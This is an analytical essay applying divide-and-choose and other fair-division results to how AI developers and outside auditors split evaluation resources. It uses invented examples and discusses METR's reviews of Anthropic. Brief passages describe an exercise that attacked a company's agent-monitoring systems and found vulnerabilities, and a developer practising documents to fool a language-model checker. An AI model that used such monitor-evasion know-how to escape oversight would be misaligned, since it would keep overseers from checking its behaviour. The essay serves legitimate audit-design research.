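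| Part (invented example) | Share in the auditor's pile | Auditor's estimate for the whole part | Real value of the whole part to the auditor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First week | 37.5% | 40 | 20 |
| Second week | 0% | 15 | 10 |
| Credits | 100% | 35 | 20 |
| Accelerator-hours | 0% | 10 | 50 |

Ignoring the sweetener, the auditor's pile is really worth 7.5 + 20 = 27.5 points to the auditor, and the developer's pile is worth 12.5 + 10 + 50 = 72.5. The auditor therefore has severe fact-based envy, though no belief-based envy. Its pile would even be worth nothing if only the accelerator-hours were useful.

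The developer made the piles that were best for itself given the auditor's estimates, and got 82.5 points. It didn't have to lie, or even want to hide the problem. If the auditor had known about the problem, the developer's best division would have been to keep both weeks and 40% of the accelerator-hours. The developer would then have had 40 + 20 + 12 = 72 points, and the auditor 20 + 30 = 50. Because the auditor didn't know, it got 22.5 points fewer and the developer got 10.5 more.

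Becoming the divider doesn't help an auditor that trusts its estimates. If it made the even split from the earlier example, it would be left with the first week and two sevenths of the credits, which are really worth 20 + 5.7 = 25.7 points.

But an auditor that knows it is uninformed can protect itself as divider by putting half of every part in each pile. Each pile is then worth exactly 50 points to the auditor whatever the real values are, provided that its values are additive and the two halves of each part are equally useful. This reverses the advice for private values, where choosing is the safer role. The drawback is that neither side gains from valuing the parts differently, so the developer also gets only 50 points.

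### What the piles can reveal

The auditor's estimates needn't be careless. Suppose it thinks there is a one in five chance of this problem, and that without it, the four parts would be worth 45, 16.25, 38.75 and 0 points. The averages are then exactly 40, 15, 35 and 10. The pile it took is worth 55.6 points if there is no problem and 27.5 if there is one, which averages 50. Over many audits, an auditor with accurate probabilities would get its half. Its losses would come in the audits where there was something to find. (This calculation gives the whole pool the same value in both cases, although an audit is arguably worth more when the model has a problem.)

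In this example, the auditor could not detect the problem from the way the developer divided the pool, because the developer wants the accelerator-hours for its own work and would make the same division with or without the problem. Inferring what the other side knows from its actions can be useful when values are interdependent, although Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that neither side can gain from doing so when values are private.

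The auditor can learn something only if the secret also affects what the developer wants. For example, a developer that has found the problem might need the accelerator-hours to fix it, and so always keep them. If a developer without the problem would make this division only half the time, the auditor should raise its estimate of the chance of a problem from one in five to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

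The auditor's pile would then be worth about 46 points on average and the other about 54. The auditor should take the other pile, leaving the developer with 17.5 points. To avoid that, a developer with the problem would have to divide the pool as a developer without it sometimes would, which might mean giving up accelerator-hours. An auditor that knows how developers without a problem behave can therefore protect itself by drawing inferences from the division, if imitating those developers leaves a developer with the problem worse off.

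Business partners face a similar difficulty when one of them runs the firm and knows what it is worth. *Partnership Dissolution and Proprietary Information* (Li, 2009) applies the buy-or-sell rule of the Texas shootout to a firm that is worth the same to both partners, only one of whom knows its value. If the uninformed partner names the price, the informed one buys when the firm is worth more than the price implies and sells when it is worth less. If the firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the informed partner then gets 3/8 on average and the uninformed one gets 1/8.

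If the informed partner names the price, each gets half of the firm's value on average. In Li's equilibrium, the informed partner names the true value, and the other buys or sells with equal probability. The uninformed partner can't follow a fixed rule, such as selling at any price above a certain level, because the informed one would exploit it. Morgan's result that divide and choose favours the chooser applies instead when both partners have some information about the value.

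Li's equilibrium suggests that the uninformed partner is protected by choosing at random, not by the honesty of the price. When that partner chooses at random, the informed partner gets the same average result from any price. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, note another equilibrium in which the informed partner names the same price whatever the firm is worth, so the other partner learns nothing about its value from the price. When they tried the arrangement in a laboratory, only 28% of outcomes were close to an equal split.

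They also quote a Canadian judge's view that the party best able to value the business should normally make the offer. The rules may have to assign that role, because *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) finds that when information is unequal, partners avoid making offers of this kind and prefer simple offers to buy or to sell.

An auditor could copy the random choice by tossing a coin. In the example, it would get either 27.5 or 72.5 points, an average of 50, whatever the developer was hiding. By its own estimates, the auditor would lose almost nothing by tossing, because the piles look nearly equal. The developer would also get 50 on average, so it would gain nothing by exploiting the auditor's mistakes.

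But an auditor has only one chance to test a model before release, and a 50% chance of getting the wrong resources may be too high. The auditor would also have to commit to the coin toss in advance. Otherwise, if the developer offered piles that looked worth 82 and 18 points, the auditor would be tempted to take the better-looking one. A developer that expected this would go back to making piles that only looked good.

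### A mechanism with guesses

Birmpas and colleagues look for a version of divide and choose that is fair according to what the items are actually worth to each party. In their model, each party has a private *signal*, which represents everything relevant that only that party knows. The parties are dividing indivisible items, and each party's valuation is a publicly known function of both signals and the items it receives. The auditor could therefore work out its own value for every pile if it knew the developer's signal.

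They first show why it isn't enough for each party to report its own signal. Suppose two parties are dividing four items, each worth the same to both parties, but only the first party knows the values. The second party has nothing to report, so the division depends entirely on the first party's report. If each item is worth 1, a fair procedure must give each party something. Suppose some report gives the first party items *a* and *b* and the second party *c* and *d*.

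If only *a* and *b* are worth anything, the first party can make the same report as before and receive both. It must do at least that well in any equilibrium, so the second party ends up with worthless items. So a procedure that is fair in the first case is unfair here. To prevent this, the second party must be able to influence the result. The mechanism of Birmpas and colleagues lets it do so by reporting a guess of the first party's signal.

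When the developer divides and the auditor chooses, the mechanism has four steps. An administrator, which could be a computer program, carries out the last three.

1. Each party reports its own signal and a guess of the other's.
2. Using only the developer's report, the administrator works out which pile the auditor should prefer in every possible split. It finds the split that would leave the developer with the most valuable pile.
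3. If that pile is worth more to the developer than its maximin share, the most it could secure by dividing the items and receiving the worse pile, the administrator uses this split. Otherwise it uses the split from Plaut and Roughgarden's version of divide and choose, which is EFX whichever pile the developer keeps.
4. Using only the auditor's report, including its guess, the administrator gives the auditor the pile that should be worth more to it. If there is a tie, the auditor gets the pile that step 2 or 3 intended for it.

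Suppose both parties report their own signals truthfully and guess correctly. The auditor can't change the piles and already receives the better one, so it has no reason to report anything else. The developer can change the piles by lying, but the auditor reports accurately and so will still get whichever pile is really better for it. Step 2 already found the developer's best split under that condition. Neither party can gain by changing its report alone, so this is an equilibrium.

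The developer gets at least its maximin share in this equilibrium because it could propose the split that defines that share, and both piles in that split are worth at least that much to it. If it gets more than its maximin share, the other pile must be worth no more than that share, so the developer has no envy. If it gets exactly its maximin share, the split in step 3 makes the result EFX.

Their Theorem 3.1 covers any two parties with equal entitlements, provided that adding an item never makes a pile worse. Whatever the signals are, the mechanism has an equilibrium that is EFX for one party and gives that party its maximin share, and is envy-free for the other. These guarantees hold when the piles are valued using the true signals, so the auditor has no fact-based envy.

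### When both sides settle on the wrong answer

Under the theorem, a fair equilibrium exists, but the parties may not reach it. For example, suppose the four parts of the invented pool are indivisible, and the developer's signal is either "problem" or "no problem". If the developer reports "problem", the administrator puts the accelerator-hours in one pile and everything else in the other. If it reports "no problem", the administrator puts the first week and the credits in one pile, and the second week and the accelerator-hours in the other.

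When the problem really exists, the results are as follows.

| Developer reports (invented example) | Auditor guesses | Developer gets | Auditor really gets |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Problem | Problem | 70 | 50 |
| Problem | No problem | 30 | 50 |
| No problem | Problem | 30 | 60 |
| No problem | No problem | 70 | 40 |

The first row is the fair equilibrium. The last row is also an equilibrium, because the developer can't get more than 70 and an auditor that believes the developer's report thinks it has the better pile. The auditor's pile is actually worth 40 points to it, and the other pile is worth 60. Its maximin share is 50, so it gets less than it could have secured by dividing with full knowledge.

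The developer gets 70 points when its report matches the auditor's guess and 30 when it doesn't. An auditor that thinks there is only a one in five chance of a problem is likely to guess that there is none. If the developer expects that guess, it would get 40 fewer points by truthfully reporting a problem.

No design can remove this weakness completely. Birmpas and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that no mechanism can both have an equilibrium for every set of signals and ensure that all its equilibria are fair, whether fairness means maximin shares or a standard even weaker than EFX. The four-item example again shows why. Suppose each item is worth 1, and a fair equilibrium gives each party two. If only the first party's two items are worth anything, the same reports are still an equilibrium, though the split is now unfair. The first party already has everything of value, and the second party,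 relying on the first one's report, can't tell that its own items are worthless.

This result holds even when valuations are additive and every item is worth 0 or 1. With private values, by contrast, some mechanisms for additive valuations have equilibria that are all fair in this sense.

The main obstacle in an audit is that the auditor has to guess where the model misbehaves. If it could do this reliably, it would already know what the piles were worth, and ordinary divide and choose would protect it. The auditor would also have to list the possible signals and work out which tests each one made useful, which it can't do for a kind of failure nobody outside the company has thought of. Birmpas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on guesses "may be practically unappealing".

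In their mechanism for unequal entitlements, the administrator uses the developer's report to set prices for the items, and the auditor receives the best set it can buy with its share. This mechanism has the same difficulty, because the fair equilibrium requires both sides to guess correctly.

Birmpas and colleagues have another mechanism for three parties, which could be used if a second auditor were added. Each party reports every party's signals, and if all the reports, or all but one, match, the administrator divides the items according to the matching reports. A single liar can't change the result when the others know the truth. But two auditors who both wrongly assumed there was no problem would overrule an honest developer.

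### Disclosure, a pilot and a right to swap

The most direct remedy is to require the developer to disclose what it knows before the auditor chooses, as seabed mining companies must do for both of the sites they propose. In the original example with divisible parts, disclosure would raise the auditor's result from 27.5 points to 50 and reduce the developer's from 82.5 to 72. The developer would only have to report results that would make one resource more useful than another, without explaining the problem in full. Here, the auditor only needs to know that fine-tuning is likely to reveal more than ordinary testing.

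A duty to disclose can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. In the example, the developer is 10.5 points worse off if it knows about the problem and has to disclose it, so it might prefer not to run the experiment. Similarly, Li finds that when the informed partner in a partnership names the price, it gains nothing from its information, so neither partner has a reason to pay to find out what the firm is worth. Developers have other reasons to test their models, but it would be safer to require certain tests before the division and make the developer disclose all the results.

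Disclosure also can't cover what the developer doesn't know, but a pilot period could reveal it by letting the auditor test the model before choosing. Suppose the auditor first gets a tenth of every part, and the two sides then divide the rest. If the pilot reveals the problem, the auditor ends up with 10 + 45 = 55 points and the developer with 64.8. If it doesn't, and the developer divides the rest as before, the auditor gets 10 + 24.75 = 34.75 points and the developer 74.25.

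The pilot has to include some of every resource. An auditor that received only credits would never find a problem that shows up after fine-tuning, and might choose its pile with more confidence than before. Time is also short, since a tenth of two weeks is less than a day and a half. The parties could hold the pilot earlier, on an unfinished version of the model, but later training might introduce new problems. OpenAI's current agreements with outside assessors are pilots in a broader sense, and Mowshowitz hopes they will lead to fuller access. Assessors could at least learn from them which resources they need next time.

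A right to swap piles would let the auditor correct its choice after the work had begun. Suppose the auditor discovers the problem at the end of the first week, when each side has used half of its credits or accelerator-hours. By then it has received 7.5 + 10 = 17.5 points of real value. Swapping would give it the second week and the remaining accelerator-hours, worth 10 + 25 = 35 points, for a total of 52.5. The developer would end up with 32.5 points instead of 82.5.

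A developer that feared such a large loss would have good reason to make fairer piles. But it could instead use up all the accelerator-hours in the first week. The auditor would then be giving up credits worth 10 points for a second week worth 10, so the right to swap would be useless. The auditor could also abuse the right. Even if it had learned nothing, it would gain 2.5 points by its original estimates if it used the first week and then swapped, while the developer would lose 50.

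Giving the auditor the right to claim one reserved resource would be less disruptive. The developer could set aside 45% of the accelerator-hours until the end of the first week, and the auditor could claim them if it found evidence that fine-tuning mattered. The claim would bring the auditor to 27.5 + 22.5 = 50 points and leave the developer with 82.5 − 13.5 = 69. If the auditor made no claim, the developer could use the hours in the second week.

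The auditor would still need a way to find that evidence, and the pile it chose contains no accelerator-hours. It would therefore need either a few accelerator-hours at the start, as in a pilot, or a disclosure from the developer. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as evidence, or on who decides.

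## When the developer owns the budget and bears the cost of what the auditor finds

The earlier sections assumed no *externalities*, meaning that each side cares only about its own share. But an auditor's findings can delay a release, embarrass the developer or force it to retrain a model. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

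The developer also owns the whole pool, so it can refuse to divide the resources, decide how much to put in, and control what the auditor actually receives after choosing a share.

### Adding the losses to the values

Let *v* be what the developer gains from a part of the pool that it holds, and *h* what it loses if the auditor holds that part instead. Suppose both are additive. If the developer holds pile D and the auditor holds pile A, the developer's net result is

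*v*(D) − *h*(A).

The two piles make up the whole pool, so *h*(A) = *H* − *h*(D), where *H* is what the developer would lose if the auditor held everything. The net result is therefore

*v*(D) + *h*(D) − *H*.

Since *H* is the same for every division, the developer prefers the pile with the larger total of *v* + *h*. It acts as if each part were worth its direct use plus the loss it avoids by keeping that part from the auditor.

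Suppose the developer in the invented example would lose 60, 10, 20 and 10 points from the four parts. The first week might be the most dangerous for the developer because a serious finding that early would leave time to postpone the release.

| Part (invented example) | Developer's use, *v* | Developer's loss if the auditor holds it, *h* | *v* + *h* | Points to the auditor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
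| First week | 20 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Second week | 40 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Credits | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Accelerator-hours | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Whole pool | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

To divide safely, the developer needs two piles that each have a combined value of 100. It can put the first week and half of the accelerator-hours in one pile (80 + 20), and the second week, the credits and the other half of the accelerator-hours in the other (50 + 30 + 20). The auditor values these piles at 45 and 55 points, so it takes the second.

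The developer now holds 20 + 15 = 35 points of direct use, while the auditor's pile would be worth 40 + 10 + 15 = 65 to it, so by the ordinary test the developer envies the auditor. But it would gain nothing by swapping. It now loses 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 points because of what the auditor holds, which leaves it with a net of 0. After a swap it would have 65 points of direct use and lose 60 + 5 = 65, again a net of 0.

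If the developer ignored these losses, it could do much worse. In the first even split from the earlier example, the developer kept the second week and a third of the accelerator-hours, worth 50 points. The auditor's pile would now subtract 60 + 20 + 6.7 = 86.7 points, leaving the developer with a net loss of 36.7.

The auditor is still guaranteed at least 50 points by its own valuation. But the first week is now harder for it to get, because the developer values that week at two fifths of the pool instead of one fifth, and so puts less alongside it. An auditor that doesn't know where the model's problems are may take the other pile, as it does here, and leave the developer with the week it most wanted to protect.

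The auditor can also face an externality. If it thinks the developer will use the accelerator-hours for dangerous research, it may want them even if it has little use for them. The same derivation applies, with the harm the auditor expects to prevent added to its own valuation of the hours.

### When losses don't add up

One serious finding may be enough to delay a release, and a second may make little difference. If the auditor would make the first finding with either pile, the developer loses the same amount whichever pile the auditor takes, so the loss doesn't affect how the developer divides the pool.

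The harm to the audit is greater if a finding depends on a combination of resources. Suppose the model has a problem that an auditor can find only with both credits and accelerator-hours, and only the developer knows this. The developer can put the credits with the second week and the accelerator-hours with the first. The developer values each pile at 50 points for direct use, and the auditor also estimates each pile's value to itself at 50. The auditor gets its half and doesn't envy the developer, but neither pile would let it find the problem. Bundling the credits with the accelerator-hours before the division would prevent this, but the auditor would have to know to ask for it.

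### Fairness with externalities

In *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang give each party a separate valuation for what every other party holds. Their model covers only benefits from others' holdings, such as running extra experiments in a colleague's idle server time. They call a division *swap envy-free* if no party would gain by exchanging piles with another, counting every effect of the exchange. The developer's split in the example passes this test.

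Brânzei and colleagues prove that two parties always have a swap envy-free division with a single cut. This also holds with additive losses, because the earlier proof still works when *v* + *h* replaces *v*.

Their definition of proportionality is harder to satisfy. It requires each of two parties to get at least half of what it would get from its favourite division. Every swap envy-free division of the whole pool meets this requirement when there are only benefits, but may not when there are losses. The developer's favourite division is to keep everything, which is worth 100 points, so it would need 50, but it gets 0. No division of this pool gives both parties half of their best result, because if the auditor gets 50 points, the developer can get at most 40.

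The proof for benefits relies on the fact that, if the other party's pile can only help you, the value to you of holding everything plus the value to you of the other party holding everything is at least as large as the value of your favourite division. In the example, the first two values are 100 and −100, which add up to 0. Brânzei and colleagues acknowledge that negative externalities invalidate some of their results, and give the example of advertising slots, where Coca-Cola suffers if Pepsi gets the best ones. *Externalities in Chore Division* (2023) studies negative externalities, but for dividing tasks that nobody wants.

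With losses, a developer that divides safely can count on

(*V* − *H*) / 2,

where *V* is its value for using the whole pool. This is the average of what it would get by holding everything and by holding nothing.

Brânzei and colleagues also prove that if a procedure can query only one effect at a time, no finite number of queries guarantees a proportional division, even for two parties. Divide and choose avoids this because the developer adds *v* and *h* before making the piles. The developer never has to report *h*, which it would want to keep private anyway, since a list of expected losses would show the auditor where to look.

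### Why a developer would take part

If the developer refuses the audit, it keeps the whole pool, worth 100 points, and loses nothing from findings. If it divides safely, it nets 0. In general, refusing gives it *V* and dividing safely gives it (*V* − *H*)/2, so taking part costs it

(*V* + *H*) / 2.

Even a developer with nothing to fear from the auditor would give up 50 points.

A developer that knows the auditor's values would give up less. It could keep the accelerator-hours, the second week and 62.5% of the first week, which it values at 82.5 points in total. The auditor's pile would subtract 22.5 + 20 = 42.5 points, leaving the developer a net of 40. Something outside the division would still have to make up the other 60.

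A law could do this by penalizing refusal. In the example, a fine of more than 100 points would be enough if the developer were certain to pay it. The developer would probably lose more than that under a ban on releasing unaudited models, because it would lose the model's income as well as two weeks of work.

Without a law, the reward has to come from customers, insurers or the developer's reputation. Suppose an audit would bring the developer 40 points in extra sales, 20 in cheaper insurance and 10 in public trust. A developer that knew the auditor's values would expect 40 + 70 = 110 points and take part. One that relied on the safe split would expect only 70 and refuse. These rewards also depend on what the auditor finds. Customers are unlikely to pay more for a model with a bad report, so the rewards mostly attract developers that expect a good one.

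Customers could put pressure on the others by treating refusal as a bad sign, but only if they could see who had refused. METR gave up that visibility in its pilot study of four companies' internal AI agents. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, so the public wouldn't have known if one of the four had left.

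A developer that is free to withdraw from an audit can influence it without asking for anything. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

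*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues more bluntly that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's later reports suggest that it can criticise the company, but they don't resolve the concern about authority, since Anthropic offered the access voluntarily.

### When an audit helps the developer

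Some developers want to be audited. A member of Anthropic's staff initiated an exercise in which METR attacked the company's systems for monitoring its own agents. METR reports that this exercise and a later one at OpenAI both uncovered new vulnerabilities, which the companies could then fix. Anthropic also says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An outside evaluator can examine that information and publish conclusions that people are more likely to believe than the company's own.

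If the benefit comes just from having been audited, it makes the developer more willing to take part but doesn't affect the piles. If it comes from a particular kind of work, it changes *h*. Suppose the auditor would use the credits to find weaknesses in the developer's monitoring, leaving the developer 15 points better off instead of 20 points worse off. Then *h* is −15 for the credits and *v* + *h* is 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would rather the auditor had them.

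The developer would most prefer to give the auditor all the credits and nothing else. It would then have 90 points from direct use and a benefit of 15, for a total of 105, slightly more than it would get by refusing. A full division would give it much less. A developer may therefore volunteer for the kinds of testing that help it and resist the rest, so its enthusiasm for one audit is weak evidence that it would accept another.

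A party may also be unhappy about an item in its own pile because it would rather the other side had it. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (2026) accounts for this when items are indivisible by measuring envy as the number of items the parties would have to remove, from either pile, before one of them no longer wanted to swap.

### Who decides the size of the pool

Divide and choose guarantees the auditor at least half the value of whatever is in the pool. If the auditor values the pool at 10% of the developer's total budget, it is guaranteed only 5% of that budget's value. To be guaranteed 10%, it would need a pool it values at 20%.

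The developer in the example has a strong incentive to keep the pool small. If it puts in only a tenth of each part, it nets 90 points from what it keeps out and 0 from the division. The auditor is sure of 5 points.

The developer can also keep the part it is most worried about out of the pool. Suppose it keeps the first week, worth 20 points to it, and pools everything else. The pool is now worth 80 points to the developer in direct use, and the developer would lose 40 points if the auditor held it all, so it can count on (80 − 40)/2 = 20 points from the division. Its total is 40 points instead of 0. The auditor's guarantee falls from 50 points to half of 60, or 30, although it still gets at least half of the pool by its own valuation.

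The problem also arises in audits that don't use divide and choose. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees, and Anthropic supplied free tokens. But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Using divide and choose to split the resources on offer would not have added anything that Anthropic had left out.

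Someone other than the developer therefore has to set the pool, or at least its minimum size and contents. A fixed percentage is hard to enforce unless outsiders can see the total. The public breakdown of compute use that Dean and Larsen propose would help, although a developer could still shrink the total by saying it had reserved some chips for customers. A list of required contents, such as the first week with the final model, would be easier to check.

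### What arrives after the choice

The auditor's share of the budget mostly stays on the developer's machines after the auditor chooses it, and the developer can still change its value. When children divide a cake, by contrast, the chooser takes the piece away.

The developer might impose a rate limit, which caps how much the auditor can use the model in a given time. In the example with losses, the auditor's share includes the second week and all the credits. Suppose the credits work only during that week, and the rate limit lets the auditor use at most a tenth of them each day. The auditor can then use only 70% of the credits in seven days. If access also starts two days late, it can use only half.

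| What the auditor receives (invented example) | Second week | Credits | Half of the accelerator-hours | Total points to the auditor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything as promised | 15 | 35 | 5 | 55 |
| Access two days late | 10.7 | 35 | 5 | 50.7 |
| Rate limit of a tenth of the credits a day | 15 | 24.5 | 5 | 44.5 |
| Both | 10.7 | 17.5 | 5 | 33.2 |

The auditor turned down a pile worth 45 points. Taking that pile would have been slightly better for the auditor with the rate limit alone, and much better with both problems. The proof that the chooser gets at least half applies to the piles as the auditor understood them when it chose.

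The developer benefits from delays and limits, though they can also have innocent causes, such as a shortage of chips. If it withholds a tenth of the auditor's pile for its own use, it gains 6.5 points from using those resources and avoids 3.5 points of losses, for a total of 10. If it withheld the whole pile, it would end up with 100 points, the same as if it had refused the audit.

The parties can deal with part of this by describing each pile more fully before the auditor chooses. If a pile contains all the credits, they should specify the rate limit, the date the credits become available, and the model version they can be used on. The auditor can then take a low rate limit into account.

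### Redactions

Publication rights affect a pile's value in the same way. Suppose 60% of the credits' value to the auditor comes from being able to publish the evidence they produce. If the developer later redacts all of that evidence, the value of the credits falls from 35 points to 14, and the value of the auditor's pile falls from 55 to 34.

Cotra explains that publishing evidence matters because it lets other companies copy safety methods that work, lets outside scientists reach their own conclusions, and shows whether the evaluator did a good job. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, people can't easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

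The terms vary even between audits of the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. They had seen only the company's internal report. METR saw far more confidential data for its November assessment, from which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. An auditor with better access may therefore be able to disclose a smaller share of what it learns.

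Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious, since details of what works could speed up the race. METR (2025) had found Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. But a developer that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers would have no way to tell whether it was true.

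METR's main protection was its right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, including one Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

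Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

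Banning redactions might not help where audits are voluntary, because an auditor may have to accept some redactions to get access at all. If the right to redact halved all of the developer's losses in the example, *H* would fall to 50 and the developer could count on 25 points from a safe split. It would then lose 75 points by taking part, instead of 100. The auditor would do better to agree on redactions before the division, for example by listing the kinds of information the developer may remove and asking a third party who has seen the evidence to settle disputes.

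### Checking delivery

An auditor can detect some shortfalls by itself, such as late access or slow replies from the model. It has a harder time telling whether the developer has provided the promised model or a complete set of logs.

A *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, could check this without exposing secrets. The auditor and the developer would agree on a short program. It might compare the developer's record of which model answered the auditor's requests with a fingerprint of the promised model, and output only "yes" or "no" each day, which would reveal very little. The processor signs a statement of exactly which program it ran, so neither side can secretly replace the program.

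Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from the kind of hardware this method uses. The program can check only the records it receives, so a developer could feed it false ones unless the auditor returned periodically to check that it was still connected to the real systems. Some checks need judgement, such as deciding whether a redaction really protects a trade secret. The parties could use a language model inside the sealed environment for these, but it might make mistakes, and a developer with its own copy of the model could practise writing documents that fooled it.

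Detecting a shortfall is useful only if the developer then has to make up for it. Because the split is even, a natural penalty is a share of the developer's own pile. In the example, each pile is worth a total of 100 points to the developer, so it gains 10 points by taking back a tenth of the auditor's pile and would lose 10 by handing over a tenth of its own. If it had to hand over two tenths for every tenth it withheld, it would lose on average by cheating whenever the chance of detection was above 50%.

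This penalty is hard to apply because the developer's pile consists mainly of the first week, which is over before the auditor's week begins. The developer could hand over any unused accelerator-hours, but not the days. The parties could instead agree to postpone the release by one day for each day of access the auditor lost. This would give the auditor its time back and give the developer a strong reason to deliver on schedule, but only if someone other than the developer had the power to hold up the release.

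## What repeated audits reveal about each side's preferences

Audits recur. METR, for example, published assessments of Anthropic in May and November 2026. If METR and Anthropic had used divide and choose both times, Anthropic would have seen which pile METR took in May and could have used that knowledge in November.

In the invented example, a developer that knows the auditor's values exactly keeps 82.5 points and leaves the auditor with 50. A developer that starts without this knowledge can get close to that result over repeated audits.

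### The repeated game

*Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties who share an identical resource in every round. Each party places some value on every slice, and these values are private and never change. The divider cuts at one point along a line, the chooser takes the left or right side, and the divider keeps the other.

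In the sequential version, the chooser sees the cut before picking a side, as in ordinary divide and choose. In the simultaneous version, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced, the chooser picks left or right before learning where the cut is. Their example was a plain cake with one cherry, which the chooser might like or dislike. The simultaneous version would be a poor rule for an audit, because an auditor that picked the left side might get almost nothing if the developer had cut at the far left end.

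### Finding the auditor's midpoint

The auditor's midpoint is the cut at which it values both sides equally. If the auditor always takes the side it prefers, each choice shows the developer whether the midpoint is left or right of the cut, so the developer can search for the midpoint by adjusting the cut in later audits.

1. It cuts at its own midpoint.
2. If the auditor takes the left side, the auditor's midpoint is to the left of the cut. If it takes the right side, the midpoint is to the right.
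3. In the next round, the developer cuts the remaining range into two parts that it values equally, and repeats step 2.
4. When the range is small enough, it stops searching. From then on it cuts just outside the range, at the end nearer its own midpoint, and keeps the side it values more.

Each choice halves the range, measured by the developer's own values, so ten rounds narrow it to 1/1,024 of the pool.

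Suppose the parts of the invented pool lie in the order accelerator-hours, second week, first week, credits. We can describe any cut by how much the developer values everything to its left. The auditor's midpoint is 62.5% of the way through the first week, which is 82.5 on this scale.

| Audit (invented example) | Developer's cut | Auditor's value for the left side | Side the auditor takes | Developer gets | Remaining range |
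|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 50 | 17.5 | Right | 50 | 50 to 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 35 | Right | 75 | 75 to 100 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 60 | Left | 12.5 | 75 to 87.5 |
| 4 | 81.25 | 47.5 | Right | 81.25 | 81.25 to 87.5 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 53.75 | Left | 15.6 | 81.25 to 84.4 |

The developer gets 234.4 points from the five audits, slightly less than the 250 it would get from five even splits. But it can now repeat the cut at 81.25 for as long as the auditor's values stay the same. Each repeat leaves the auditor with 52.5 points, and by the end of the sixth audit the developer has more points than even splits would have given it.

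Brânzei and colleagues measure how much less the divider gets over *T* rounds than it would have got if it had known the chooser's midpoint from the start. If the chooser always takes its preferred side, this total shortfall grows only in proportion to log *T*, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The chooser still gets at least half in every round, but rarely much more.

### Hiding the midpoint

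An auditor can mislead the developer by sometimes taking the side it values less. Suppose it acts as if its midpoint were at 70, where the second week ends and the first week begins. When the developer cuts at 75 in the second audit, the auditor takes the left side, worth 35 points to it, instead of the right side, worth 65. The developer wrongly concludes that the midpoint is between 50 and 75, so it cuts at 62.5 and 68.75 in the next two audits. The auditor takes the right side both times and gets 77.8 and 75.5 points.

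Over the four audits, the auditor has received 270.8 points, compared with 260 if it had always taken the better side. If the developer stops searching and repeats its last cut, the auditor will keep getting 75.5 points per audit instead of about 52.5. But if the developer tries a fifth cut, at 71.9, the auditor will have to give up another 42.5 points or stop misrepresenting its preferences.

*Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018) gives a two-day example in which the chooser gives up almost nothing by lying. The chooser values the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5 of the cake at just under 50 points and the stretch from 0.5 to 1 at just over 50. The divider cuts at 0.5 on the first day, and the chooser knows that the next cut will move by 0.1 towards whichever side the chooser takes. If the chooser takes the better side both days, it gets about 110 points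 in total. If it takes the left side on the first day, the second cut is at 0.4, and it can then take the right side, which contains everything it values, for a total of about 150.

An auditor that lies by taking the side it values less loses least when the cut is close to its midpoint, which is also where the lie hurts the developer most. At the cut of 81.25, the auditor would lose 5 points by taking the worse side, and the developer would lose 62.5. A developer that expects some lying can repeat each cut many times, go by the majority of the auditor's choices, and leave a margin for error when it narrows the range that could contain the midpoint.

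This works, but slowly. Suppose the developer knows that the auditor will give up at most about *T*^α pools' worth of value over *T* rounds, where α is less than 1. Brânzei and colleagues show that the developer can then limit its own shortfall to about *T*^((1+α)/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, and that some auditors can force a shortfall that large. With 10,000 rounds and α = 1/2, an auditor that gives up about 100 pools' worth of value could leave the developer about 1,000 short, ignoring constants. If the developer doesn't know α, the best general guarantee is a shortfall of at most about *T*/log *T*.

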